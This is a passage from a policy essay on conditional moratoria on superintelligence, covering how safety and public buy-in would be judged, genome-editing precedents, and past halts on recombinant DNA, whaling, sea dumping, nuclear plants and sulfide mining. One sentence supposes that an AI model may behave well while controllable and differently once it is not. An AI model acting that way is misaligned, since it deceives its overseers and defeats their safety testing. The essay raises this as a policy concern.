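Ball argues that a conditional prohibition is circular. He says researchers have to build superintelligence, or at least large parts of it, and study it in a constrained setting to find out whether it is safe, but a ban on development would stop them. If governments made an exception for one approved group, that group would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, which Ball also considers dangerous.

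*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes a reply to Ball's argument from a commentator called Simeon. He argues that developers can prove safety before building, and that governments already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power. Tegmark's nuclear example supports the first claim, since a reactor's builder has to present the risk calculation before construction starts. But engineers base that calculation on earlier reactors and tested parts, and the first superintelligence would have no predecessors of its kind.

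A better reply is that a treaty could relax its limits in stages. Finke imagines gradually raising the computing power that developers may use. Researchers could study each generation of systems before the council allowed the next, so they would always be judging a small step beyond what they had already tested. This reduces the circularity but doesn't quite remove it. A model that behaves well while people can still control it may behave differently once they can't, and no test of a weaker model can rule that out.

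The objection therefore succeeds against a ban that forbids all work towards superintelligence while requiring evidence that only such work could produce. Arkin's moratorium on autonomous weapons had the same problem, because it might have halted the prototypes needed to justify lifting it. A ban can permit supervised research, but someone must then decide who does it. The MIRI researchers envisage a globally monitored project, and Finke warns that such a project could become powerful compared with any single state. This resembles the monopoly Ball fears, though it is less alarming for many governments to monitor the project than for one to control it.

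### If nobody can ever prove it safe

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks superintelligence will never be proven safe. In *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), he argues that people cannot fully predict or explain the decisions of a system more intelligent than they are, or completely verify the system, since whatever checks it also needs checking. He has compared the search for a way to keep superintelligence safe forever to the search for a perpetual motion machine. Stop AI bases its demand for a permanent ban on much the same claim. If the claim is true, a moratorium that lasts until safety is proven will never end.

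The usual reply is that nobody should ask for proof. Zvi, who signed the statement, agrees that nobody can ever prove a superintelligence safe, but says the aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as with most other things. Stuart Russell's remark in Hardin that the statement only requires adequate safety measures fits this view, since adequate measures may fall well short of certainty. A demand for scientific consensus is not a demand for proof either, because scientists agree on many things they cannot prove mathematically.

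This answers the strict form of the objection. A weaker form remains, because the risk has to stay acceptable for as long as the system exists. A risk of 0.1 per cent a year would stay under a ceiling of 1 per cent if the council looked five years ahead, but the total would be about 2.5 per cent over 25 years and about 9.5 per cent over a century. A treaty that set a ceiling without specifying the period would not settle whether such a system passes. If it specified a very long period, hardly any system could pass, and Yampolskiy would be right in practice.

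Whether permanence counts against the moratorium depends on what a person wants from superintelligence. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody should build it, so a permanent halt would give him the result he wants. Someone who hopes that superintelligence will cure diseases would regard the same halt as an enormous loss. Both could fairly ask the moratorium's supporters what evidence would change their minds. Supporters who could not think of any would be asking for a permanent ban and should say so.

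### Who would capture the judge

*Capture* happens when people who stand to gain from a decision come to control whoever makes it. Ball mainly fears capture by people who want to stop AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. Useful AI will threaten many established businesses and professions, and he expects them to use a licensing agency as a "cudgel" against it.

In the debate, Ball illustrated how the verdict on a model could depend on who judges it and what they are asked. He would not support a law requiring the Supreme Court to vote publicly on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but it would not worry him much, because he expects the justices would clear a useful model unanimously. If union representatives and other interested parties had to decide whether the same model would be good for the economy, they might well reject it.

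Tegmark agreed that such decisions could become very political. He proposed starting with one narrow question, the one about overthrowing the government, and arguing about the rest later. This would make it harder to block a model for threatening jobs. But the narrow question would not satisfy everyone who signed the statement, since some signed because they feared for workers or for human dignity.

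The companies have at least as strong a motive to capture the judge. Finke expects them to put great effort into meeting any condition for lifting the ban, whatever its purpose, which could mean passing the test without reducing the danger. Tegmark would exclude experts who work for the companies. That seems right for the final vote, but many of the people who understand frontier models best work there. A council without them would depend on the companies for information, so it would need the power to inspect models and run its own tests. The exclusion also wouldn't cover academics who hoped for a job or grant from the same companies.

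Who needs to capture the judge depends on what happens if no decision is made. If a moratorium continues until someone lifts it, a company has to win a favourable verdict, while opponents of AI only have to prevent one, perhaps by keeping the council short of members or money. A treaty like Finke's expires unless the parties act, so the companies would benefit from inaction.

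## Who would judge that the public has agreed

The signatories require both scientific agreement and "strong public buy-in" before the prohibition on superintelligence is lifted. Anyone turning the second condition into law would have to specify which public must agree, how many people, when, and whether they could later change their minds.

### What "strong public buy-in" leaves open

"Buy-in" is a looser word than "consent". When FLI announced the statement, it complained that companies were pursuing potentially dangerous technology without "broad public consent". A patient can refuse consent to an operation, whereas managers often seek buy-in for a plan they have already made. The signatories presumably mean something close to consent, since the prohibition would continue without buy-in.

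A superintelligence built in one country could endanger people everywhere, which is a reason to ask the whole world. But the answer could depend on how governments combined the votes. Suppose three countries have 100 million, 20 million and 10 million adults. In the largest country, 60 per cent of adults want to lift the prohibition, as do 40 per cent in each of the others. Then 72 million of the 130 million adults are in favour, or about 55 per cent, but majorities in two of the three countries are opposed. If every country had to agree, the six million opponents in the smallest could keep the prohibition in force for everyone.

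"Strong" suggests more than a bare majority, but it is unclear who would be counted. In Britain's 2016 referendum, 51.9 per cent of voters chose to leave the European Union, but they made up only about 37 per cent of the registered electorate. A drafter could require a two-thirds majority or a minimum turnout, either of which would make the prohibition harder to lift.

The statement does not require the public's approval to come after scientists' agreement that superintelligence is safe. People might approve of it years earlier because a company had promised them cures. If their support then fell, the earlier approval might or might not still count. It would be better to ask the public after the scientists had reported, since people would then know what risk they were accepting.

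It also doesn't say how the prohibition would be restored if the public later turned against superintelligence. A government could let approval expire after a few years, or ask the public again before each larger training run. Once a superintelligence existed, withdrawing consent might achieve little, because people might be unable to switch it off.

### Polls, referendums, parliaments and assemblies

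The main ways of measuring consent differ in who controls the question and in what happens after people have answered it.

| Method | Who frames the question | Who has no say | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | Whoever pays for it | Everyone outside the sample | No |
| Referendum | Usually a government or parliament; in some countries, campaigners with enough signatures | Children and most foreign residents | Depends on national law |
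| Vote in parliament | Ministers and legislators | Voters, except through their representatives | Yes, until parliament changes the law |
| Citizens' assembly | The organisers, with the experts they invite | Everyone the lottery misses, and those who decline | Usually not |

A poll is cheap, and researchers can repeat it in many countries. But many respondents will never have thought about superintelligence, so the wording could easily affect their answers. In October 2025, the month of its statement, FLI published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults. The survey's margin of error of 2.2 percentage points accounts for chance in who was sampled, but not for the effect of the wording. An AI company could publish a poll with its own questions.

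Petitions are even less suitable. The Future of Life Institute has collected 71,390 signatures for its statement, including 5,000 through the campaign group Ekō. The signatures show that many people care about the subject, but a petition does not count those who disagree.

A referendum gives every voter a direct say, but usually only a choice between yes and no, so someone who would accept superintelligence only under public ownership could not express that condition. Legislators can attach such conditions. In 2015 the British Parliament legalised mitochondrial donation, which uses a donor's egg to replace faulty DNA outside the cell's nucleus. Daughters born this way can pass the change on to their own children. After scientific reviews and a public consultation, the House of Commons approved the technique by 382 votes to 128. A quarter of those voting were opposed, so there was no consensus,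 but the result was clear and had legal force. However, people elect legislators on many issues at once, so a government could win an election on taxes and then claim public support for superintelligence.

A *citizens' assembly* is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery to resemble the population, who study an issue and make recommendations. *Deliberative Polling*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a *deliberative poll* as one in which participants answer a questionnaire, read briefing materials, question experts in small groups and then answer again. Both methods aim to find out what the public would think if it were well informed, which may differ from what the wider public thinks.

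Ireland has used citizens' assemblies and referendums together. In 2018 two-thirds of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban on abortion, as an assembly had recommended. In 2024 voters heavily rejected two amendments on the family and care that grew out of another assembly's work, although the government had changed the wording. An assembly can therefore prepare a question for voters, but it is not a reliable substitute for a referendum.

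### Citizens' assemblies on AI

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly held in French-speaking Switzerland over four days in November 2025. The centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses, and 734 people completed a survey. Of these, 177 were willing and available to attend, and a weighted lottery chose 40 of them.

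People who volunteer for four days of discussion differ somewhat from those who do not. Among survey respondents who gave their politics, 11.2 per cent placed themselves clearly on the right, compared with 6.8 per cent of the volunteers. The lottery partly corrected this, raising the share to 8.1 per cent in the final group.

The 40 members agreed on 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. They did not propose a halt to AI development. In the earlier survey, 63 per cent were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, but this was not among the five issues the assembly chose to work on. Members did ask for limits on AI's capacity to make decisions by itself.

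By the end, the members reported a more favourable view of AI on average. Learning about the subject may have reassured them, or the choice of speakers may have influenced them. A professor from the EPFL AI Center gave the introductory talk, and one proposal was for lasting public funding of AI research, with EPFL as an example of a possible recipient. Members nevertheless rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. The proposals are not binding, and the organisers offer them as a basis for further discussion.

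Other exercises have covered narrower subjects. In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers. The researchers compared them with control groups, which helps separate the effect of deliberation from other changes in opinion. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* reports on an assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, on how the county administration should use AI. Its members wanted AI to support officials without replacing democratic accountability, and presented their report to the county council in July 2026.

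In Ireland, a parliamentary committee has twice recommended a citizens' assembly on AI. In June, the committee's vice-chair, James Geoghegan, was still urging the government to set one up, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a permanent one in Britain.

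None of the completed exercises produced a verdict on superintelligence. They show that randomly chosen people can discuss AI and agree on detailed proposals, but anyone judging public buy-in would have to ask such people a much harder question.

### The same two conditions for editing human embryos

Ten years before FLI's statement, scientists had already combined a safety condition with one of public agreement, for *heritable genome editing*. This means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos and using them to start a pregnancy, so that descendants may inherit the change. *Somatic* editing treats other cells in one patient's body.

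In December 2015, scientists and ethicists met in Washington for the first international summit on human gene editing. According to the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the organising committee concluded that clinical use would be irresponsible "unless and until" the safety issues had been resolved and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". The committee expected to revisit the question regularly as knowledge and opinion changed.

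The last words of that condition make it narrower than FLI's. Society could agree to edit embryos to prevent a fatal disease and still refuse to let parents choose taller children, whereas FLI's condition covers the development of superintelligence as a whole.

The committee did not settle which society had to agree. It recognised each nation's authority to regulate within its borders, but it also wrote that the human genome "is shared among all nations". Nor did it name anyone to judge whether society had agreed. It asked the national academies to set up an international forum that could inform governments and recommend rules.

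### How the public condition weakened

Just before the second summit, in Hong Kong in November 2018, news broke that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had edited embryos and that twins had been born. He said he had wanted to protect the twins against HIV. The organising committee called the procedure irresponsible, citing a weak medical reason, a poorly designed protocol, poor protection of the people involved and a lack of transparency. He Jiankui later spent three years in prison.

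The same committee dropped the requirement for consensus in the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), whose criteria for future use include independent oversight, a compelling medical need and "attention to societal effects". A researcher can pay attention to societal effects even if most people object. The committee expected public acceptability to vary between countries. It considered the risks too great to permit clinical trials yet, but thought it was time to define a path towards them.

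Four members of the 2015 committee who were not on the 2018 one, including the geneticist Eric Lander and the philosopher Françoise Baylis, tried to restore the condition. In March 2019, they and 14 others published a call for a moratorium in the journal *Nature*. MIT Technology Review's *CRISPR experts are calling for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019) presented their call as a response to He Jiankui, whom the first summit's warning had not stopped.

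Lander and his colleagues proposed that every country forbid clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave notice, consulted other countries, evaluated the use openly and established broad societal consensus within its own borders. The public that had to agree was therefore the country's own. Foreigners could object to the use but not veto it, although in a passage that UNAM Global republished, the signatories asked governments to show "due respect to the opinions of humankind".

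People with different aims could support the moratorium on editing the human germline, as they could the moratorium on autonomous weapons that Heyns proposed. According to BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline*, its proposers did not want a permanent ban. But the Center for Genetics and Society's *Moratorium on Germline Gains Momentum* supports it in the belief that careful and inclusive deliberation would lead to a permanent ban.

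The third summit, in London in 2023, moved away from consensus again. Its organisers called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time" and noted that societal debate was unfinished. But the minimum conditions in the Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023) are reasonable standards of safety and efficacy, legal approval and rigorous oversight. Legal approval gives the public some influence wherever an elected parliament decides, but it does not require consensus, and in a dictatorship it may not require public support at all. Inf'OGM reported that a coalition called Stop Designer Babies criticised the summit for discussing so little of what the technology means for society.

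### Embryo-editing companies and the ten-year moratorium

By 2025 companies had begun to enter the field. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three American startups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, that were considering editing embryos for pregnancies. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and one of them, Cathy Tie, launched Origin Genomics. The new company, which for now does only research, promises to "advance only when safety thresholds are met" but does not promise to wait for public agreement.

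In May 2025, three organisations representing the gene and cell therapy industry and its scientists asked for a ten-year global moratorium. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) gives safety, weak regulation and the lack of ethical consensus as reasons. Tim Hunt, the alliance's chief executive, said the question was for "all of us". But ten years could pass without consensus, and the moratorium would then end unless it was extended.

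The organisations' later descriptions of the moratorium differ on whether public agreement is a condition for ending it. When they reaffirmed the moratorium that November, in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), they wanted editing to stay off-limits until there were robust governance, a compelling medical justification and evidence of safety over several generations. They did not list public agreement as a condition. In August 2026, Smith and Hunt (2026) included it again in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, asking for a moratorium until legal and ethical frameworks existed and "society reaches a consensus on its use".

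These organisations have a commercial reason for caution, since many of their members sell or develop somatic therapies and they fear that a scandal over edited babies would damage trust in the whole field. Their concerns about safety may still be valid, but this commercial interest would make them poor judges of whether the public had agreed.

In the United States, Congress is the judge in practice. Since December 2015, it has barred the FDA from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The ban is a clause in spending laws, so it lasts only if legislators keep renewing it. Tie told NPR in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) that she hopes enough safety data will persuade Congress to lift it. If Congress lifted the ban for that reason, it would be treating proof of safety as sufficient, without anyone having tested whether there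 was a societal consensus.

South Africa has tried to consult more widely. Its research ethics council included a section on heritable genome editing in its 2024 guidelines, then withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates raised concerns. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) describes the national dialogue that followed in October 2026. Participants did not decide whether to permit heritable editing and called for broader public deliberation first.

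Eleven years after the first summit, no country has a law that explicitly permits heritable editing, and neither of the original conditions has been met. The precedent therefore cannot show how anyone would judge that the public has agreed, but it does show how easily the requirement can disappear, because committees rewrote it at successive meetings without any public decision to drop it. The superintelligence statement could lose its requirement for public agreement in the same way if each new group of experts restated its conditions. Pressure for binding rules on genome editing continues. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026), from the news site Fingerlakes1.com, reports that Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson have called for international standards with credible oversight.

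### Whether anyone can find a societal consensus

Baylis gave the fullest defence of the public condition in her 2019 book *Altered Inheritance*. In her view, consensus requires more than a majority vote but does not require unanimity. She treats it as the result of a process in which people with different values discuss what kind of world they want and look for a decision they can all live with, even if it is not their first choice.

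Critics doubt that such a decision exists for heritable editing. Some people think it wrong to alter an embryo's genes for any purpose, while others think it wrong to make a family pass on a fatal disease when doctors could prevent it. Discussion can clear up misunderstandings, but the two sides may still disagree afterward. If so, requiring consensus would in effect ban heritable editing for as long as both views persist.

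Baylis can reply that people often accept a decision they opposed if they think the process was fair. This is plausible, and it makes consensus easier to reach than agreement on the ethics. But somebody must still decide when the discussion has lasted long enough and whether the losing side has accepted the result. Lander, Baylis and their co-signatories left both decisions to national authorities, so in practice a government would declare that its own country had reached a consensus.

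In *Global citizen deliberation on genome editing* (2020), the political scientist John Dryzek and colleagues proposed a global citizens' assembly as a way to hear from people outside national politics. It would bring together at least 100 lay people from around the world with no professional stake in the technology. They would hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations to governments and international bodies.

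An assembly of 100 would have about one member for every 80 million people, so most countries would have none. It could not consent on humanity's behalf, but it could show whether people from very different societies move closer to agreement when given the same evidence and enough time. If they remained divided, that would be good evidence against any government's claim of consensus. The Living Library's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* lists a similar assembly among several options for consulting the world about AI.

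### Why safety might not be enough

The basic argument for a consent condition is that people exposed to a risk should have a say in whether anyone takes it, even if experts consider it small. A surgeon who is confident in an operation still needs the patient's permission. Experts can estimate the chance of harm, but they have no special authority to decide that other people should accept it in return for a benefit. Even if every scientist agreed that the risk of extinction from superintelligence was below 1 per cent, a person could reasonably refuse that risk if most of the gains would go to a few companies.

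Safety experts may also be answering too narrow a question. Participants in the South African dialogue thought that even reliable gene editing would leave concerns about unequal access, eugenic misuse and the effect on people with genetic conditions. Likewise, a superintelligence that obeyed every instruction could put most people out of work, and technical expertise can't determine whether that would be a good world to live in.

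Both technologies are also hard to contain. The 2015 summit committee warned that genetic changes would be difficult to remove from the population and would not stay within one country. People who disliked the result could not simply opt out, so they have a stronger claim to a say beforehand.

The comparison with surgery is limited, however, because a patient decides only for herself, whereas a public vote decides for everyone. If 70 per cent approve of superintelligence, the other 30 per cent face its risks without having consented. Requiring unanimity would solve that problem but let one person stop anything. So the condition can't provide consent in the medical sense, but it can provide democratic authority, which is still better than letting a company decide alone.

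### What a majority might get wrong

One objection is that the public may refuse something safe that a minority badly needs. Nicole Ezra, who told her story to NPR, has an inherited condition that causes growths in the digestive system, which can become cancerous. Surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was 13. She and her husband have tried to have a child through IVF, using only embryos without the mutation, but lost the one pregnancy that resulted. They have donated affected embryos to the company Origin and invested in it.

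Most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disorder can already use embryo testing. Editing would mainly help the very few whose embryos would all inherit the disorder, a group far too small to win a vote. Donrich Thaldar, a law professor at the University of KwaZulu-Natal, argues that the constitutional right to make one's own reproductive decisions should cover heritable editing, so the state would have to justify any restriction. On this view, requiring a consensus first wrongly puts the burden of proof on those who want to use editing. Tie makes a similar case on moral grounds, telling NPR that if the technology can be proven safe and can help so many people, "it is unethical to not pursue this research".

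Her argument is strong if safety is the only concern, but her opponents deny that it is. It also applies only partly to superintelligence. Parents who edit an embryo mainly affect their own child and that child's descendants, whereas a company that builds a superintelligence may affect everyone alive, so it has a weaker claim to decide privately. But refusing superintelligence could also do much more harm than refusing embryo editing. If a safe superintelligence could cure common diseases, people would die while the public decided, and many of them might have voted in favour.

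The opposite objection is that a majority may accept a danger that falls on other people. The scientific condition in FLI's statement gives some protection against this, but not against harms that scientists aren't asked to judge. Voters with secure jobs could approve a technology that ruins people with insecure ones, and one country's voters could approve a system that puts people in other countries out of work.

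Future generations cannot vote on either prohibition. The philosopher John Harris rejects their lack of consent as an objection to genome editing, because no child consents to the genes it is born with and parents always decide on its behalf. He is right that a rule requiring the consent of the unborn would forbid having children. Present voters can still consider their descendants' interests, though voting does not require them to.

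Asking the public about one use at a time, as the 2015 summit committee proposed, would ease the first objection. A public that opposed designer babies could still let a few families avoid a fatal disease. The same approach works for ordinary AI tools, which people could accept in hospitals and reject in policing. It is much harder to apply to superintelligence, which has no single use for the public to approve.

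## How five earlier conditional moratoria ended

Five earlier conditional moratoria are old enough to have an outcome, whereas no government has yet had to decide whether the conditions for editing human embryos have been met. Biologists ended one of the five after seven months, and diplomats turned another into a permanent ban. The halt on commercial whaling is still in force, although the scientific work meant to inform its review has ended. Two American states made halts depend on evidence that no one ever produced. One has repealed its halt, and the other is studying whether to do the same.

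### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from different organisms and join the pieces, producing *recombinant DNA*. They usually copied it inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut. Some worried that bacteria carrying, for example, tumour virus genes might escape from a laboratory and spread.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (July 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. For experiments with ordinary animal DNA, they asked only that scientists weigh their plans carefully.

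Berg and his colleagues worded the condition for lifting the halt in two ways, neither of which required anyone to show that the experiments were safe. Near the start of their letter, the halt was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards *or* had developed adequate methods to stop the molecules spreading. Near the end, it was to last until scientists had attempted an evaluation *and* achieved "some resolution of the outstanding questions".

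An international meeting of "involved scientists" was to decide when the experiments could resume. The letter's eleven signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the technique. Invention & Technology's *The Dna Dilemma* lists both among the members of Berg's panel. The decision was therefore largely in the hands of scientists who wanted to do the experiments.

Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them observed the moratorium. In February 1975 about 150 scientists and some lawyers met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California.

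They had little new evidence about the hazards, but they had a plan for containment that combined physical barriers in the laboratory with strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside it. This plan satisfied the "or" version of the condition. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead with precautions matched to the estimated risk, and that the most dangerous ones should wait. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into guidelines for the research it funded. It relaxed the guidelines over the following years, as further work suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated.

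### Commercial whaling

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC), a treaty body that sets catch limits, voted to cut the limits for all commercial whaling to zero from the 1985/86 season. In the IWC's official text, *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, the members promised to keep the provision under review, "based upon the best scientific advice", and to make a comprehensive assessment by 1990. They would then consider setting other limits.

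This lifting condition is weak because it obliged governments to consider a change without saying what finding would require one. In its *Statement issued at the conclusion of the special Commissioners' meeting* (2002), the International Whaling Commission explained that the wording "implied" that better science might make catches possible again. It said governments had made the original decision because scientific uncertainty made it hard to agree on catch limits and because they had "differing attitudes to the acceptability of whaling". The 1982 text mentions scientific advice but provides no way to settle whether whaling is acceptable.

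The member governments judged whether the condition for ending the moratorium had been met. Changing a catch limit takes three-quarters of the votes cast, so slightly more than a quarter can keep it at zero.

The commission's Scientific Committee spent more than eight years developing the Revised Management Procedure, a new method of setting catch limits designed to be safe even with poor data. According to The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*, it would have forbidden catches from any population below 54 per cent of its natural size. For a while the procedure seemed likely to end the moratorium. The Los Angeles Times' *World Ban on Whaling to Continue* (1992) reported that a compromise in Glasgow had apparently moved the commission a step closer to allowing whaling again.

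At its Kyoto meeting in May 1993, the commission declined to adopt the procedure, although the committee had backed it unanimously. Philip Hammond, the committee's British chairman, resigned from the chair but stayed on as a member. In his resignation letter, he asked what the point of a scientific committee was if governments treated its unanimous recommendations "with contempt". He told the newspaper that the governments' reasons were political.

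A reader's letter in The Independent, *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, asked whether Hammond expected a minority of nations intent on whaling to dominate the commission. The objection has some force, since the treaty left the decision to governments, which were entitled to consider more than whale numbers. Hammond pointed out that adopting the procedure would not have ended the moratorium. Governments still had to debate whether whales could be killed humanely and how observers would catch cheats. But if those questions were separate from the scientific one, they were hardly a reason to reject the scientists' answer.

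A year later the International Whaling Commission did accept the procedure, but kept catch limits at zero pending agreement on an inspection system and other matters. By 2001 members were negotiating over how to track whaling ships, who would pay for inspections and whether to keep a DNA register of every whale killed. In 2006 they acknowledged that the talks had reached an impasse.

Some opponents would have objected to commercial whaling under any inspection system. Animal People's *NGOs ask IWC to boost whale-watching, not whaling* (1995) describes a statement that campaigners planned to offer the commission, in which they argued that commercial whaling "cannot now be justified" even if someone could show that it was sustainable.

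The whaling moratorium remains in force, but its zero catch limits do not bind Norway and Russia, which objected and never withdrew their objections, as the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* records. Japan withdrew its objection in stages during 1987 and 1988. In September 2018 the commission rejected a Japanese proposal to reopen commercial whaling, and a majority declared that the commission's purpose was now to protect whales permanently. Japan left the commission in June 2019, stopped its Antarctic hunt and began commercial whaling in its own waters, with catch limits that it says follow the Scientific Committee's procedure.

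### Dumping radioactive waste at sea

The London Convention of 1972 prohibited countries from dumping highly radioactive waste at sea but let them dump waste of lower radioactivity with a permit. In February 1983 its parties called for a suspension of all radioactive dumping. According to *Dumping of Radioactive Wastes at Sea*, a later resolution published by the International Maritime Organization, the suspension was to last until the parties received the final report of an expert meeting. The suspension could therefore end once the report was delivered, whatever it concluded.

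The suspension was voluntary. Asked about the moratorium, a British minister told Parliament, "No such moratorium is in force" (Hansard, 1983), because the resolution had not changed the convention. But British transport unions refused to handle the waste that year, and Britain never resumed dumping.

The experts reported in 1985 that they had found no scientific or technical reason to treat sea dumping differently from other ways of disposing of the same waste. Read literally, the condition had been met. The parties nevertheless extended the suspension and set a broader condition. They asked for studies of the political, legal, economic and social aspects of dumping, of the alternatives on land, and of whether anyone could prove that dumping would do no significant harm. The last question moved the burden of proof to the countries that wanted to dump.

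While an intergovernmental panel worked on these studies, support grew for a ban that did not require proof of damage. ICSF, an organisation that supports small-scale fishing communities, described demands for a "precautionary approach" and a Danish proposal, backed by other Nordic countries, to ban the dumping of both radioactive and industrial waste. In October 1993 the Russian navy dumped liquid radioactive waste in the Sea of Japan. Japan, which had once hoped to dump waste in the Pacific, then supported a permanent ban.

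The parties adopted a ban on dumping nuclear waste at sea the following month. The Los Angeles Times' *37 Nations Vote to Ban Dumping of Nuclear Waste in Oceans* reported that each country had 100 days to opt out. Britain abstained but later decided to accept the ban, according to Hansard. Russia did not accept it until 2005.

The question had changed from whether dumping radioactive waste at sea was more dangerous than the alternatives to whether countries should use the sea for this purpose at all, although the scientific findings had not become more alarming. The parties promised another scientific study within 25 years, so even the permanent ban has a scheduled review. Almost everything is slightly radioactive, so the ban also depends on a definition of what counts as radioactive. The 1993 resolution, published by the IMO, recognises the International Atomic Energy Agency as the body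 competent to set that definition.

### New nuclear plants in California

California's legislature halted new nuclear plants in 1976 because the United States had no permanent place to put spent reactor fuel, which stays dangerous for many thousands of years. *Section 25524.2* of the California Public Resources Code exempts certain reactors at two named sites. No other fission plant may go ahead until the state's Energy Commission finds that a "demonstrated technology or means" for disposing of high-level waste exists and that the federal government has approved it.

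The condition involves three decisions, each made by a different body. A federal agency has to approve the technology, and the state commission has to make its finding. The state legislature can then reject the finding within 100 legislative days. A company that wanted to build a reactor could not meet any part of the condition by improving its reactor.

Two utilities sued, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), accepting the state's argument that its concern was economic. California argued that without a disposal method, reactors might run out of storage space and have to shut, and that nobody could estimate the eventual cost. A state halt "grounded in safety concerns" would have been unlawful because only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety, so the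 ruling affects how drafters word such laws.

The utilities replied that the real motive was safety. Legislators had passed the law as an alternative to Proposition 15, a ballot measure that referred to harm to California's land and people. Voters rejected the measure in June 1976. Proposition 15 would have required the state to judge whether a disposal method was safe, whereas the law requires it only to determine whether an approved method exists. The justices accepted California's stated economic purpose. They thought that trying to discover legislators' real motives was often unsatisfactory, since members of the same majority may have different motives.

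The Energy Commission has never found that anyone has demonstrated a disposal technology or that the federal government has approved one, according to *AB 2647* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications. The federal government was supposed to begin collecting spent fuel by 1998, and Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the permanent site, but legal, technical and managerial problems stalled the project.

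In 2026 Lisa Calderon, a Democratic member of the State Assembly, introduced AB 2647, which would have exempted reactors with federally licensed designs from the condition (Davis Vanguard, 2026). Legislators turned the bill into a study before its first committee hearing, and the governor signed it on 30 September. The final text requires the Energy Commission to assess the case for new reactors and recommend any changes to the moratorium by the start of 2028 (GovBuddy, *AB 2647*, 2026). The moratorium continues until the legislature acts on such a recommendation.

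Calderon did not claim that anyone had solved the waste problem. Penn (2026), in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*, reports that lawmakers now worry much less about spent fuel than about reaching the state's goal of entirely clean electricity by 2045. New Jersey has already acted on similar reasoning. Its new law, described in FOX 5 NY's *NJ lifts 50-year block on new nuclear power plants*, replaces a waste-disposal requirement from the 1970s with one for modern storage. Lawmakers there called the old standard "an obsolete and artificial barrier".

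Opponents of new reactors also have reasons that go beyond the written condition. In Sierra Daily News' *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium*, a campaign group cites waste first, then weaker federal oversight, the danger of military attack and the cost of recent reactors. Opening a waste repository would not address the last three objections.

### Sulfide mining in Wisconsin

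Copper and zinc often occur in sulfide rock. When miners expose this rock to air and water, it can produce acid that washes heavy metals into streams and groundwater. In April 1998 Wisconsin stopped issuing permits to mine such ore until applicants could point to mines that had avoided this pollution.

The Wisconsin Legislature's *1997 Wisconsin Act 171* (1998) required one sulfide mine in the United States or Canada to have operated for at least ten years without polluting water, and one to have been closed for at least ten years without polluting water. The applicant supplied the information, and the state's Department of Natural Resources checked it and decided whether the requirements were met. Campaigners called the law "Prove It First".

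The legislators anticipated some ways of cheating. They defined pollution as damage that a legal proceeding had found to break an environmental law. Under that definition alone, a dirty mine could have passed if nobody had prosecuted it, so they also required the department to check monitoring data from any mine it relied on. They excluded mines on the federal list of the most contaminated sites and mines whose owners had disappeared, leaving nobody liable.

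They were less clear about whether a single mine had to pass both tests, which would have required at least 20 years of clean history. The department accepted that one mine could pass the first test and a different mine the second. The Sierra Club's *History and background* says this contradicted the law's intention and had already made the law a compromise.

Even a perfect example would have shown only that someone had once run a clean mine, so an applicant who satisfied the moratorium still needed an ordinary permit. The condition avoided the circularity that Ball finds in a ban on superintelligence, because the evidence could come from mines elsewhere, which the moratorium did not affect.

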